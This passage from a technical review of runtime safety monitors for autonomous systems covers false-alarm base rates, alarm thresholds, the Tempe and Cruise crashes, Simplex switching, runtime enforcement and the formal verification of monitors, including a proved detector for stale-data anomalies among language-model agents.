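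At the threshold with the best accuracy, FailureSpot's average first alarm came slightly before the average start of a failure. This result is promising but weakly supported, because Ma and colleagues identified the threshold from the test results, which an operator would not have in advance. Some alarms may also have come late, with much earlier ones offsetting them in the average. Ma and colleagues measured time as a share of each run's length, so the result does not show how many seconds a person or a controller would have to act.

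Another weakness is that a threshold calibrated on a tidy table may not suit a cluttered one. To address this, *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) adds runs with distracting objects, different backgrounds and reworded instructions to SAFE's training and calibration data. On a real robot arm with π0 and α = 0.1, this raised the F1 score from 0.17 to 0.30. Those scores correspond to detecting roughly a tenth and a fifth of the failures, so the monitor still missed most of them.

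Less strict thresholds gave better scores, but the comparison with a trivial monitor is sobering:

| Real robot, average F1 for α from 0.1 to 0.9 | π0 | π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| SAFECAST | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| An alarm in every run | 0.73 | 0.77 |

Most runs in these tests failed, so a detector that raised an alarm in every run would usually be right. SAFECAST clearly improved on SAFE, but with π0 its F1 score was lower than such a detector's. F1 also counts only whole runs and does not measure whether an alarm came in time.

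The extra calibration runs can make a monitor too tolerant. For OpenVLA in simulation at α = 0.02, adding them only to the calibration data lowered F1 from 0.84 to 0.73, presumably because successful runs in cluttered scenes had high scores and raised the threshold. Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not restore the formal guarantee when conditions change, and performance may still drop under changes the added runs do not represent.

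### Why most alarms can be false

The tests above contained many failures. On the road, danger is rare, and this changes what an alarm means. Suppose one window of driving in 10,000 is dangerous, and a monitor detects 99% of the dangerous windows and gives a false alarm in 1% of the safe ones. In a million windows, the result is:

| | Dangerous | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 99 | 9,999 | 10,098 |
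| No alarm | 1 | 989,901 | 989,902 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms are real, or about one in 100. In general, if b is the share of dangerous windows (the base rate), d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of real alarms is

d × b / (d × b + f × (1 − b))

Detecting more of the dangerous windows hardly increases the share of alarms that are real. Even if a monitor detected all 100 dangerous windows, only one in 100 alarms would be real. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.01% would raise that share to about half.

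Engineers can also raise the base rate by using a sensitive monitor only where danger is more common, such as near a stopped school bus. If one window in 100 is dangerous there, half of the same monitor's alarms are correct.

The practical effect of a false-alarm rate also depends on the length of the window. With one-second windows, a 1% rate means about 36 false alarms per hour of driving. A 5% rate for whole runs means a false alarm in one of every 20 runs, which is far more tolerable despite the higher percentage.

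The surgical study shows how much a high failure rate in the test set can inflate the share of alarms that are real. With the wrist camera, 306 of 308 alarms were real, because the test set had four failed runs for every successful one. If only one run in 1,000 failed and the monitor's detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, about one alarm in 27 would be real. The same calculation applies when people review alarms about software agents.

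### What a miss and a false alarm cost

A monitor that is right once in 100 alarms may still be worth having. An alarm is worthwhile if the expected harm it prevents exceeds the expected cost of a needless response. If p is the probability of danger, L the loss that a timely response prevents and c the cost of a false alarm, the monitor should raise an alarm when

p × L > (1 − p) × c, or p > c / (c + L)

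If a collision is 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop, an alarm is justified whenever the probability of a collision exceeds about 0.1%. If a failure is ten times as bad as a needless stop, as it might be when a robot drops a cup, the probability has to exceed 9%.

Most monitors produce scores instead of probabilities, so in practice engineers compare thresholds by their total loss. The next table uses invented detection and false-alarm rates for a million windows, 100 of them dangerous. Each false alarm has a loss of 1.

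| Threshold | Detection | False alarms | Total cost if a miss costs 10 | If a miss costs 100 | If a miss costs 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 0% | 0% | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| High | 80% | 0.01% | 300 | 2,100 | 200,100 |
| Medium | 95% | 0.1% | 1,050 | 1,500 | 51,000 |
| Low | 99% | 1% | 10,009 | 10,099 | 19,999 |

The high threshold gives the lowest overall loss in the first case, the medium one in the second and the low one in the third. A monitor with the wrong threshold can be worse than no monitor. No statistical method can choose the threshold, because how serious a miss is depends on what people are prepared to accept.

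The harm from a false alarm also depends on the response. Slowing down slightly does little harm beyond making the system somewhat less available, so it can have a low threshold. Emergency braking on a motorway may cause a rear-end collision, so it needs stronger evidence. People who have seen 99 false alarms may also ignore the next alarm, a harm that a table like this leaves out.

### Waiting for more evidence

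A simple way to reduce false alarms is to respond only after several alarms in a row. If errors in successive windows were independent, requiring two alarms in a row would lower the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.01% and the detection rate only from 99% to 98%. About half of the alarms would then be real.

Errors in successive windows are rarely independent. A shadow that looks like an obstacle in one camera image usually looks like one in the next. That may be why requiring three alarms in a row barely helped Cheng and colleagues' collision monitor on the motorway.

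Waiting also delays the response. At 20 checks a second, two further checks take a tenth of a second, in which the car closing at 12 m/s covers 1.2 m. If it waits a full second, it covers 12 m, and the gap it needs when the danger first appears grows from 15.6 to 27.6 m. Whether there is time to wait depends on how early the first warning comes, so a rule that is sensible for distant obstacles can lead to a collision with near ones. One remedy is to shorten the wait as the time to collision falls.

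### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The car was driving itself, with an operator behind the wheel. The timeline in the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), includes a delay that Uber had added to suppress false alarms.

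| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 s | The radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle. |
| 5.2 to 1.5 s | The classification keeps changing between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. |
| 1.2 s | The software predicts that she will be in the car's path and recognises the danger. The delay begins. |
| 0.2 s | The delay ends. The car sounds a warning and starts to slow down gently. |
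| 0 s | The car hits her at about 39 mph (63 km/h). |

Uber called the delay "action suppression". Its developers worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently, so the system held back its braking for one second after detecting an emergency, while it checked the danger or the operator took over. It would then brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision. In Tempe, hard braking could no longer do so, and the car only began to slow.

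Braking at once would probably not have prevented the collision either. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was travelling at about 19 m/s and was roughly 22 m away. At 7 m/s², the hardest braking the software allowed, it would have needed about 26 m to stop. But full braking from that moment would have reduced the impact speed from 17 m/s to about 8 m/s, which a pedestrian is much more likely to survive. The actual reduction would have been smaller, because the brakes take time to reach full force.

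The software took 4.4 seconds to get from first detecting Herzberg to recognising the danger, and then waited another second for confirmation. Each time its classification of her changed, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path and treated her as a new object. It therefore discarded several seconds of consistent evidence that something was moving towards the car's lane. Its design also made no allowance for pedestrians who cross the road away from a crossing.

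The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks as a contributing factor. The delay made the car depend on the operator in emergencies where a second mattered most. After the crash, Uber removed the delay and changed the software so that the car would brake hard even if braking could only soften the impact.

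## What the system does after an alarm

How early an alarm must come depends on what the system does next. A car that only has to brake hard can manage with a later warning than one that first asks a remote operator for help. Engineers therefore have to choose the response before they can say how quickly the monitor must detect a problem.

### The time budget

The warning time a system needs is the sum of four parts:

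t_needed = t_sensing + t_decision + t_switching + t_manoeuvre

Sensing is the time until the danger shows up in the monitor's data. Decision is the time the monitor takes to calculate, plus any wait for confirmation. Switching is the time needed to activate the fallback and get a response from the brakes or motors. After these delays, the manoeuvre must still start early enough to succeed.

Suppose a car is heading for a flooded stretch of road at 20 m/s. Sensing takes 0.2 s, the decision 0.3 s and switching 0.1 s. On the wet road the car can brake at 5 m/s², so it needs 40 m to stop. It would cover that distance in 2 s at its current speed, so it must start braking at least 2 s before it would reach the water. The total is 2.6 s, or 52 m. Other responses need far more warning:

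| Response | Sensing, decision and switching | Wait for a person | Manoeuvre | Warning needed | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard braking at 5 m/s² | 0.6 s | None | 2 s | 2.6 s | 52 m |
| Gentle braking at 2 m/s² | 0.6 s | None | 5 s | 5.6 s | 112 m |
| Hard braking after a remote operator replies | 0.6 s | 8 s | 2 s | 10.6 s | 212 m |

If the monitor can recognise the water from 80 m away, only the first response works.

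Average delays can be misleading. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and other physical AI systems, recommends analysing the whole path from sensor to actuator, including the slowest cases. If the decision in this example occasionally takes 2 s instead of 0.3 s, the car will sometimes need 86 m to stop and end up in the water.

The survey also warns that stopping is not always safe. A robot that freezes while balancing may fall over, and one that is carrying a person or a hot object may have to put its load down first. Stopping such a robot safely takes longer, so the alarm has to come earlier.

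### Switching to a verified controller

The Simplex architecture, which *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) traces to work by Seto and colleagues, gives a system two controllers. The advanced controller performs well, but nobody can verify it, perhaps because it is a large neural network. The baseline controller is simpler and less capable, but engineers have proved that it is safe. A decision module, also verified, determines which one is in control.

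The baseline controller can help only if it takes over in time. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state recoverable if the baseline controller can keep the system within its safety limits from that point on. A car 1 m behind another and closing fast is in an unrecoverable state even though it has not crashed yet. In terms of reachable sets, a recoverable state lies outside the baseline controller's failure set.

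*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) gives the switching condition precisely. Let x be the current state, u the command that the advanced controller proposes, and η the time until the next check. The module must switch to the baseline controller if

Reach_{≤η}(x, u) ∩ U ≠ ∅ or Reach_{=η}(x, u) ⊄ R

where U is the set of unsafe states and R the set of recoverable ones. The first part is true if the command could lead to an unsafe state before the next check. The second is true if the system could be in an unrecoverable state when that check comes. If both are false, the advanced controller can safely keep control for one more period.

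This condition keeps the system safe indefinitely if it starts in a recoverable state, because in each period either the system ends in another recoverable state or the baseline controller takes over while it can still succeed.

The car in the earlier example is closing at 12 m/s and needs a gap of 15.6 m to avoid a collision. The advanced controller proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s². If the module checks every 0.1 s, the car will be 1.2 m closer at the next check and closing at 12.2 m/s, so it will need 16.1 m. The module must therefore switch now if the gap is below 17.3 m. If it checks only once a second, this threshold rises to 33.5 m. A module that checks less often has to intervene much earlier, so it will interrupt the advanced controller more often.

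A common shortcut is to shrink the set of recoverable states by the greatest distance the system could move in one period, and to switch whenever the system leaves the smaller set. This is easier to calculate, but it ignores the proposed command, so the module may take control from an advanced controller that is already braking correctly.

The proof assumes that the model of the car's movements is right, that the module knows the true gap, and that the safety software runs. As *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out, the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the advanced controller. If both controllers and the decision module share a computer and it crashes, there is no fallback.

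### Switching back

Once the baseline controller has made the system safe, the advanced controller can resume its task. If the module switched at the same boundary in both directions, the car could switch to the baseline controller at 17.2 m, switch back at 17.4 m and repeat this many times a minute. This rapid switching, called chattering, can make a system unstable even when each controller is stable by itself.

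One remedy is to return control only when the system is well inside the safe region. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) measures the distance from a stable operating point with a function V(x) = xᵀPx, where the matrix P sets how much each part of the state counts. The safe region is V(x) ≤ c, and the module switches back only if

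V(x) ≤ αc

for a chosen α between 0 and 1. With α = 0.5, the system has to get down to half the limit first.

*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) instead uses a dwell time, the minimum period for which the baseline controller must stay in charge so that the system can settle. A designer could require both. But the car can meet both conditions while the advanced controller is still faulty, and it will then keep returning to the edge of the safe region, only less often. A limit on the number of switches per journey would catch this.

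The change of controller can also be abrupt. The dynamic-weighted version of Simplex softens it by mixing the two controllers' commands and gradually changing their weights. However, the average of two safe commands may be unsafe. If one controller steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right, the averaged command would send the vehicle straight into it. Engineers would have to verify the mixture as well as the baseline controller.

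### Correcting single commands

Runtime enforcement is less drastic because it leaves the original controller in charge and changes only individual commands. In Sarwar and colleagues' cruise-control example, the enforcer uses a hybrid automaton, a set of driving modes that each have equations for the car's motion and conditions for staying in that mode. The car may accelerate only while the gap is above 100 m, and it must start to slow down when the gap falls to 70 m.

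The faulty controller sends a command once a second, but the enforcer can also act between commands. At 5.22 s, the gap is about to fall below 100 m and no command is due, so the enforcer inserts one to hold the current speed. On a laptop processor, the enforcer took an average of 4.67 milliseconds to handle each command.

One formal requirement is transparency: the enforcer must not change a command that satisfies the specification. Whether this prevents needless interventions depends on the specification. When the enforcer blocks an acceleration command at 79 m, the car is closing at only 5.5 m/s. Braking at 6 m/s², the limit Sarwar and colleagues use elsewhere in the example, it could match the other car's speed within about 2.5 m. The command broke the automaton's 100 m condition but posed no immediate threat to the 10 m gap the automaton was supposed to protect.

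An enforcer also needs a safe command to substitute. Sarwar and colleagues call a rule enforceable only if, from every permitted state, at least one action leads to another permitted state. A rule that only requires a car to stay more than 10 m behind another is not enforceable, because if the car is 11 m behind and closing fast, no command can keep the gap above 10 m. The method works only for automata whose future states software can calculate, and Sarwar and colleagues have not yet tried it on a physical system.

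Enforcement suits a controller that is usually right but occasionally issues a bad command. If the controller's whole plan is wrong, correcting commands one at a time may not produce a sensible manoeuvre, and switching to a complete fallback is safer.

### Waiting until the pilot can no longer act

The US Air Force began using the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on its F-16 fighters in 2014. Pilots can lose track of the ground or lose consciousness in a hard turn, and an unconscious pilot cannot respond to a warning. The system repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up at about 5 g, and compares that path with a stored terrain map. If the path comes too close to the ground, the system takes over, then returns control to the pilot.

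The designers ranked their requirements in an unusual order: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and only then prevent collisions. Fighter pilots often fly low and dive steeply on purpose. If the system kept interrupting them, they would have good reason to turn it off, and it would no longer protect them.

For example, an aircraft diving at 200 m/s at an angle of 30 degrees loses 100 m of height every second. If it takes one second to roll upright, it loses 100 m, then about another 135 m in the pull-up. The automatic recovery can therefore wait until the aircraft is about 235 m above the ground, plus a safety margin. A pilot who needs two seconds to notice the danger and react, and then flies the same recovery, would have to start noticing it by about 435 m. If the aircraft is still diving at 250 m, the pilot probably won't recover in time.

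Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16, credits the system with saving more than ten pilots. This is strong evidence that an automatic response can work outside a laboratory, but the count does not include the times the system intervened needlessly or failed to act.

Ground collision is also an unusually easy problem, because the ground does not move, a map shows where it is, and the same manoeuvre works almost every time. A car has to deal with other road users whose movements it cannot look up, so no single manoeuvre is always safe.

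### Handing the problem to a person

Some problems have no good automatic response. Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *Connected Dependability Cage*, propose a series of responses for automated cars, with a remote operator as the last resort:

1. If several perception models disagree about an object near the car, the system excludes the model that differs from the majority.
2. If the scene is unlike the training data, the car switches to a simpler perception program without machine learning. This program groups laser measurements and fits shapes to them, such as rectangles for vehicles and cylinders for pedestrians.
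3. If the car cannot continue safely, it makes a controlled stop.
4. If the car cannot resolve the problem itself, it alerts an operator and transfers responsibility for safety and control. The operator can change the driving mode, order an emergency stop, drive the car remotely or send someone to help. The car regains control only after the operator confirms that the problem is over.

To limit nuisance alarms, the first monitor compares only objects inside a zone around the car, so a disagreement about a distant parked van has no effect. The zone changes with speed, steering angle and braking distance.

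Aslam and colleagues tested the two monitors separately on a Volkswagen ID.3 in a car park. In the first test, they attached a poster of a car to a box and put the box in the road. The camera model classified it as a truck, while the laser model did not recognise it as a vehicle. When the box entered the zone, the monitor detected the disagreement and the car made an emergency stop. Two models that disagree cannot form a majority, so this test could not show whether the system can identify the faulty one.

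In the second test, a person lay in the road. The anomaly monitor flagged the unfamiliar posture and triggered an emergency stop. Aslam and colleagues then retrained the perception model on recordings of the scene, and the monitor no longer raised an alarm. The alarm is now unnecessary only if the car's ordinary software stops for the person it recognises. The result provides little evidence about other unusual postures, because the researchers repeated the scene they had used for retraining.

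These tests show that the monitors can trigger a stop, but they provide no detection rate or false-alarm rate. The researchers have not yet tested the automatic switch to the simpler perception program. That program might also be poor at detecting a person lying down, who does not look much like an upright cylinder. The tests did not measure how long an operator needs to understand a scene and take over, which is the largest item in the time budget above. For anything urgent, the car has to slow down or stop by itself before asking for help.

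Developers surveyed in *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* nevertheless relied heavily on people. Automatic actions, including changes to the mission, made up only 30% of their answers about handling violations, and 14% of the answers treated a violation like any other system failure. Only 3% involved taking control away from a person, as Auto GCAS does.

The survey appeared in 2025, but its data are from April to June 2019. Of all respondents, 40% worked in the space industry and only 9% in automotive. A spacecraft team may have hours to consider an alarm, so these answers are a poor guide to what driverless-car companies do now.

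### When the response causes the harm

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but hit her, then stopped. It then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet (6 m) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h). She survived with serious injuries.

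The engineering firm Exponent investigated the crash for Cruise's lawyers, and Cruise published the findings in January 2024. The software had detected the collision but wrongly classified it as a side impact. It therefore pulled the car over to avoid blocking traffic, when it should have kept the car where it was. The pedestrian's legs remained visible to one of the car's cameras, but the software did not track them.

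Pulling over is a reasonable response to a minor scrape. The mistake was to choose it on the basis of a single, fallible classification. A car that stays put after a scrape blocks a lane for a while, whereas one that drives off with someone underneath may kill them. If the second outcome is 10,000 times as bad as the first, the comparison of errors used for alarm thresholds implies that the car should stay put whenever the chance that someone is trapped exceeds about 0.01%.

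In November 2023 Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars so that they would remain stationary after this kind of crash. Staying put has risks too, for example in a fast lane or next to a fire. A safer design would stop the car by default and move it only after a second sensor or a remote operator had found the area around and under it clear.

### What the UN rules require

On 24 June 2026, the United Nations' vehicle-standards forum adopted its first rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations, lists the two texts as UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26.

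Regulation No. 185 will enter into force on the day it counts as adopted, around the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the countries that belong to the underlying agreement object. In a notice dated 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) gave those countries six months to do so. That is longer than the expected wait of about a month reported in UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

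Until then, the UN rules on driver assistance apply to cars with a human driver. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the European Union's legal database, driver assistance systems may fail to recognise some conditions, and the driver is expected to be in control at all times. The EU's own approval rules for fully automated vehicles, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), are already in force.

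Many of the new UN duties fall on the manufacturer. It must show that the system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as safely as a competent human. It must also have an audited safety management system, monitor its vehicles in service and report on their performance. Each vehicle has to record safety-relevant data.

Proposals from the months before adoption give more detail about what the vehicle itself should do, although they are not the final text. In *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), from the engineering standards body SAE, a vehicle that leaves its operational design domain would have to aim to stop in a safe location and obey traffic rules, whether or not a person is available to take over. A June proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), concerns how a system responds to failures, for example by using backup components or removing some driving functions.

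The draft rules call the intended result a "mitigated risk condition" and require manufacturers to report when a vehicle needs to reach one and fails. According to SAE's *ADS* (2026), the rules do not require a report if the vehicle reaches the condition but stops in an unsafe place, or if a conflict with other traffic occurs on the way. An injury like the one in San Francisco would presumably lead to a report on other grounds. But if a car makes the same kind of mistake and nobody is hurt, regulators might never hear about it.

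## How the monitor itself is verified

A monitor can fail in three ways, and each requires different evidence to rule out. For example, a monitor might enforce the rule that a car must keep a gap of at least 10 m. A programmer may write the comparison the wrong way round, so that the code does not implement the rule. The code may be correct, but the rule may miss the hazard because it ignores speed. Or the code and the rule may both be sound, but the radar in the real car may overestimate the gap by 3 m.

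*Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "verification", which means showing that a monitor's code matches its specification, from "validation", which means showing that the specification enforces what people intended.

### Does the code implement the rule?

NASA writes monitors for experimental drones and rovers in Copilot, a stream language like RTLola. A compiler translates each monitor into C, so a mistake in the compiler could put a bug into many monitors. Proving a whole compiler correct has taken other teams several years. Scott and colleagues instead spent just under a year building CopilotVerifier, which checks each translation separately.

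The tool translates the Copilot specification and the C code into logical formulas. It then proves that the two start in matching states, and that if their states match before a step and they receive the same input, they raise the same alarms and their states still match afterwards. By induction, they behave identically for as long as they run. For example, the specification for a thermostat that averages the last five temperatures describes an endless stream, but the C code has only five memory slots, which it overwrites in turn, so the proof has to show that those slots always hold the right five values.

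The tool exposed several bugs in Copilot. In one, the function that returns the sign of a number gave 1 for zero instead of 0. A monitor that used this function to tell whether a gap was shrinking could have treated a constant gap as a shrinking one.

NASA's Langley Research Center has flown drones with monitors whose C code had been proved to match their specifications. The monitors warned of dangerous mode changes, such as a switch to autopilot without a GPS signal. The proof did not cover time or memory use, so the team used randomised tests and measurements to show that the monitors stayed within their limits. The proof also assumes that the Clang compiler translates the C code into machine code correctly. It shows that the specification and the code apply the same floating-point operations in the same order, but this does not rule out harmful rounding errors.

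For temporal logic, *Efficient Runtime Monitoring with Metric Temporal Logic* (2013) proves that its monitoring algorithm returns "true" exactly when the rule holds. Take the rule "the car has stayed stopped since a stop command that came at most 10 s ago". The algorithm stores the age of the latest such command, so it doesn't have to search the whole trace. Suppose that age was 6 s at the previous reading. If the next reading comes 3 s later and the car is still stopped, the rule holds, because the command is now 9 s old. If the reading comes 5 s later, the command is 11 s old, so the rule fails unless there is a new command.

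A proof on paper can contain mistakes, so *Formalizing MLTL Formula Progression in Isabelle/HOL* (2024) uses software to check every logical step. The proof covers a method that rewrites the rule after each reading to leave only the unfinished part. If a drone must arrive within 10 steps and has not arrived after one, the rule becomes "arrive within 9 steps".

A machine-checked proof may cover something slightly different from the monitor that runs. *FCP* (2026) describes a compiler that produces monitors as hardware designs. Its proofs cover a transcription of those designs, while simulation tests the designs themselves. The simulations exposed three defects in the compiler. Afterwards, the designs matched the reference on all 1,747,852 cycles compared. To measure the comparison's sensitivity, the researchers tried 1,840 small changes to the designs, and the comparison detected 1,436 (78%).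 Some of the undetected changes may not have affected the monitor's behaviour, but the comparison could also have missed real faults.

### Carrying a safety proof over to the real system

Proofs can also cover the monitored system, but a safety proof about a model applies to the real system only as far as the model fits it (*Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, 2019). *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) checks this fit at runtime.

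Their example is a water tank with a maximum level m. At least every ε seconds, a controller measures the level x and sets a flow f, which is positive when the tank fills and negative when it drains. The model allows any flow between −1 and (m − x)/ε, so the tank cannot overflow before the next measurement. Mitsch and Platzer prove that

(0 ≤ x ≤ m and ε > 0) → [α*] (0 ≤ x ≤ m)

Here α is one round of the model, in which the controller chooses a flow and the water level changes. The star means any number of rounds, and the square brackets mean "after every possible run".

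The real controller may be a different program, and a real valve may stick. The monitor therefore takes two successive measurements and checks whether the model could have gone from one to the other. With x⁺, f⁺ and t⁺ for the new level, the flow and the time elapsed, the conditions are:

- −1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/ε
- x⁺ = x + f⁺t⁺
- 0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε
- x ≥ 0 and x⁺ ≥ 0

Suppose a 100-litre tank holds 99 litres and the controller must measure the level at least every 2 seconds. The highest permitted flow is then 0.5 litres per second.

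| Flow | Next measurement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 99.8 litres after 2 s | Pass |
| 0.8 | Any | Fail, because the tank could overflow within 2 s |
| 0.4 | 99.9 litres after 2 s | Fail, because the level rose more than the model predicts |
| 0.4 | 100.2 litres after 3 s | Fail, because the measurement came too late |

If the tank starts at a safe level and every check passes, the model could have produced the whole sequence of measurements. The proof covers every state the model can reach, so the current state must be safe. *Slow Down, Move Over* uses the same argument to apply its proof about RSS to pairs of successive states of a car.

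A theorem prover derives these conditions automatically. It starts from the statement "some run of the model leads from the old values to the new ones" and simplifies it by replacing the repeated rounds with a single one, solving the equation for the water level and removing everything that is always true. The remaining arithmetic depends on the measurements, so the running system completes the proof by filling them in. This is quick because the difficult reasoning is already done.

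The tank may overflow before the monitor has compared two measurements. Mitsch and Platzer therefore add a controller monitor, which checks each command before it reaches the valve, and a prediction monitor, which accounts for possible disturbances until the next measurement. If the actual flow can exceed the command by 0.1 litres per second, a command of 0.5 could raise the level from 99 to 100.2 litres. The prediction monitor rejects that command and permits at most 0.4. After a failed check, the system switches to a fallback shown to be safe in the model, much as in the Simplex architecture.

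A failed check means that the system has departed from its model, which may or may not be dangerous. Real measurements almost never match a prediction exactly, so a monitor built from an exact model would trigger the fallback far too often. Engineers can include sensor errors and disturbances in the model, but they then have to prove that the looser model is safe.

The monitor's guarantee also depends on the sensors. If a tank's level sensor always reads 2 litres too low, the differences between measurements are still correct, and every check can pass while the tank overflows. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends ModelPlex to systems whose sensors measure only part of the state, but no proof covers a sensor error that the model assumes cannot happen.

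The last step, turning the formulas into a running program, can introduce new errors. *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic* adds machine-checked proofs of the monitor's arithmetic and a verified checker for the original safety proof, which leaves less unverified software to trust.

### A proved detector for language-model agents

*Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (Khan, 2026) applies proofs to language-model agents that share a memory. In one invented example, an agent reads that a trip starts on 14 June. While it spends several seconds preparing a flight booking, the user changes the date to 21 June through another agent. The first agent then books the old date, although no component has malfunctioned.

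Database researchers call such a pattern an anomaly. It breaks a written rule and may be quite common, so the word has a different meaning here from an unusual input. This pattern, stale generation, occurs when one agent reads a value, another agent replaces it with a different one, and the first agent then finishes its work. The detector also looks for three other patterns:

- A tool disappears after an agent has planned to use it.
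- A result survives although it depends on cancelled work.
- Actions take effect in a different order from the one the agent intended.

Khan used Verus, a verification tool for Rust programs, to prove the detector sound (every pattern it reports is in the trace) and complete (it reports every trace that contains a pattern). The guarantee is weaker for cancelled work, because an ordinary log does not show which results depended on a cancelled operation. The detector instead looks for a value that no surviving operation wrote. The proof covers this broader condition, but such a value may have been there from the start, so an alarm about cancelled work can be false.

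In a separate study, Khan measured how often stale generation affected an agent's decision. For each detected case, Khan gave an agent the same context again, replacing the stale value with the current one, and recorded whether the decision changed.

| Agent's task | Cases in which the decision changed |
|---|---|
| Assigning a priority (controlled test) | 150 of 200 (75%) |
| Reviewing a document | 43 of 43 (100%) |
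| Resolving a support ticket | 18 of 33 (55%) |
| Writing a definition | 0 of 100 (0%) |

The reviewer and the writer worked on the same document, so only 43 of their 143 cases, or 30%, affected a decision. The writer did not depend on what it had read. In the last three rows, the stale value was always an empty entry that the agent had read before anyone filled it in, so these rows provide little evidence about outdated dates or prices. A language model judged whether the free-text decisions differed, and a person who checked 60 of its judgements agreed with 59.

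At least 70% of the alarms in the document task were nuisance alarms, even though the detector is proved to apply its rule correctly. The share could be higher, because even a changed decision may do no harm. Khan suggests adding an estimate, based on the agent's role, of how likely a stale value is to matter. The proof would not cover this estimate.

### Does the rule capture the hazard?

A proof about the code preserves any mistake in the rule. He, Schumann and Yu, in *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, describe a monitor for an aircraft that taxis along a runway. They want an alarm if a large heading error h lasts for more than 10 seconds, and print this rule:

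G(|h| > 10° U[0,9 s] |h| ≤ 8°)

At a heading error of 9 degrees, neither half of the rule is true, so a correct monitor immediately reports a violation. An aircraft recovering from an error of 11 degrees would therefore trigger an alarm on its way back to 8. The rule G(|h| > 10° → F[0,9 s] |h| ≤ 8°) is closer to the stated intention.

Model checking can find some mistakes of this kind. Engineers describe the hazard separately from the rule, and the model checker searches for an execution that obeys the rule but reaches the hazard. Khan tested whether requiring every agent to read the latest value in memory would prevent decisions based on outdated values. The model checker found a counterexample after exploring 1,934 states. One agent read an entry, another agent changed it, and the first agent then acted on the old value. This execution obeyed the rule because the value was the latest one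 when the first agent read it.

The model should contain the monitor, the system and the fallback together, because parts that work separately can fail in combination. For example, the car closing at 12 m/s needs 15.6 m to avoid a collision. Suppose its monitor checks the gap four times a second and raises an alarm when it finds a gap below 15.6 m, and the fallback then brakes. At one check the gap is 15.8 m, so there is no alarm. At the next it is 12.8 m, and braking can no longer prevent the crash, even though the monitor and the fallback both meet their specifications. A model checker would produce this sequence as a counterexample, and engineers could fix the design by raising the threshold to 18.6 m.

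The number of possible executions limits the size of system that model checking can cover. Khan's largest complete search covered two agents, one memory entry and three operations, and it took 38 seconds to explore about 9.3 million states. With three agents and six operations, the model checker had passed 150 million states after 10 minutes without finishing or finding a violation. A violation found in a small model can also occur in a larger one that contains the same agents, but finding none in the small model does not show that the larger one has none.

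Model checking also misses any behaviour that the model omits. If the modelled radar always reports the true gap, the search will never find a crash caused by a wrong reading. Cameras and neural networks are especially hard to model faithfully. Someone still has to specify which hazard to check for. Even when the model is good, engineers still have to turn it into a program, which *From Timed Automata to Go* describes as a major challenge, particularly when the program has to work with older, unverified software.

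### Does the monitor work on the deployed system?

Fault injection tests a monitor by causing faults on purpose. Engineers choose a fault, such as a frozen sensor, and decide where it occurs, when it starts and how long it lasts. They then record whether the monitor raises an alarm and whether the fallback succeeds in the time left. In the emergency-braking study, for example, Gautham and colleagues corrupted a status signal and delayed messages.

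Many faults do no harm, so it helps to repeat each fault-injection test with the monitor's response switched off. An alarm was necessary if the system reaches a hazard in this second run, and a nuisance otherwise. If the monitor raised no alarm, that counts as a missed detection only when the system reaches a hazard. The results depend on the choice of faults, because a monitor that detects every frozen sensor may still miss one that drifts slowly.

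Engineers can use simulation to repeat dangerous situations thousands of times, but a simulated camera may produce cleaner images than a real one. An operator can avoid this problem by running a new monitor in cars on the road, without letting it act, and comparing its alarms with what happened. This soon gives a good estimate of the false-alarm rate, because nearly all driving is safe. The rate of missed detections takes far longer to estimate, because danger is rare and misses often leave no record.

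### How many tests are enough

Suppose a monitor detects the danger in all of 300 independent tests. If its true miss rate were p, the chance of this perfect result would be

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

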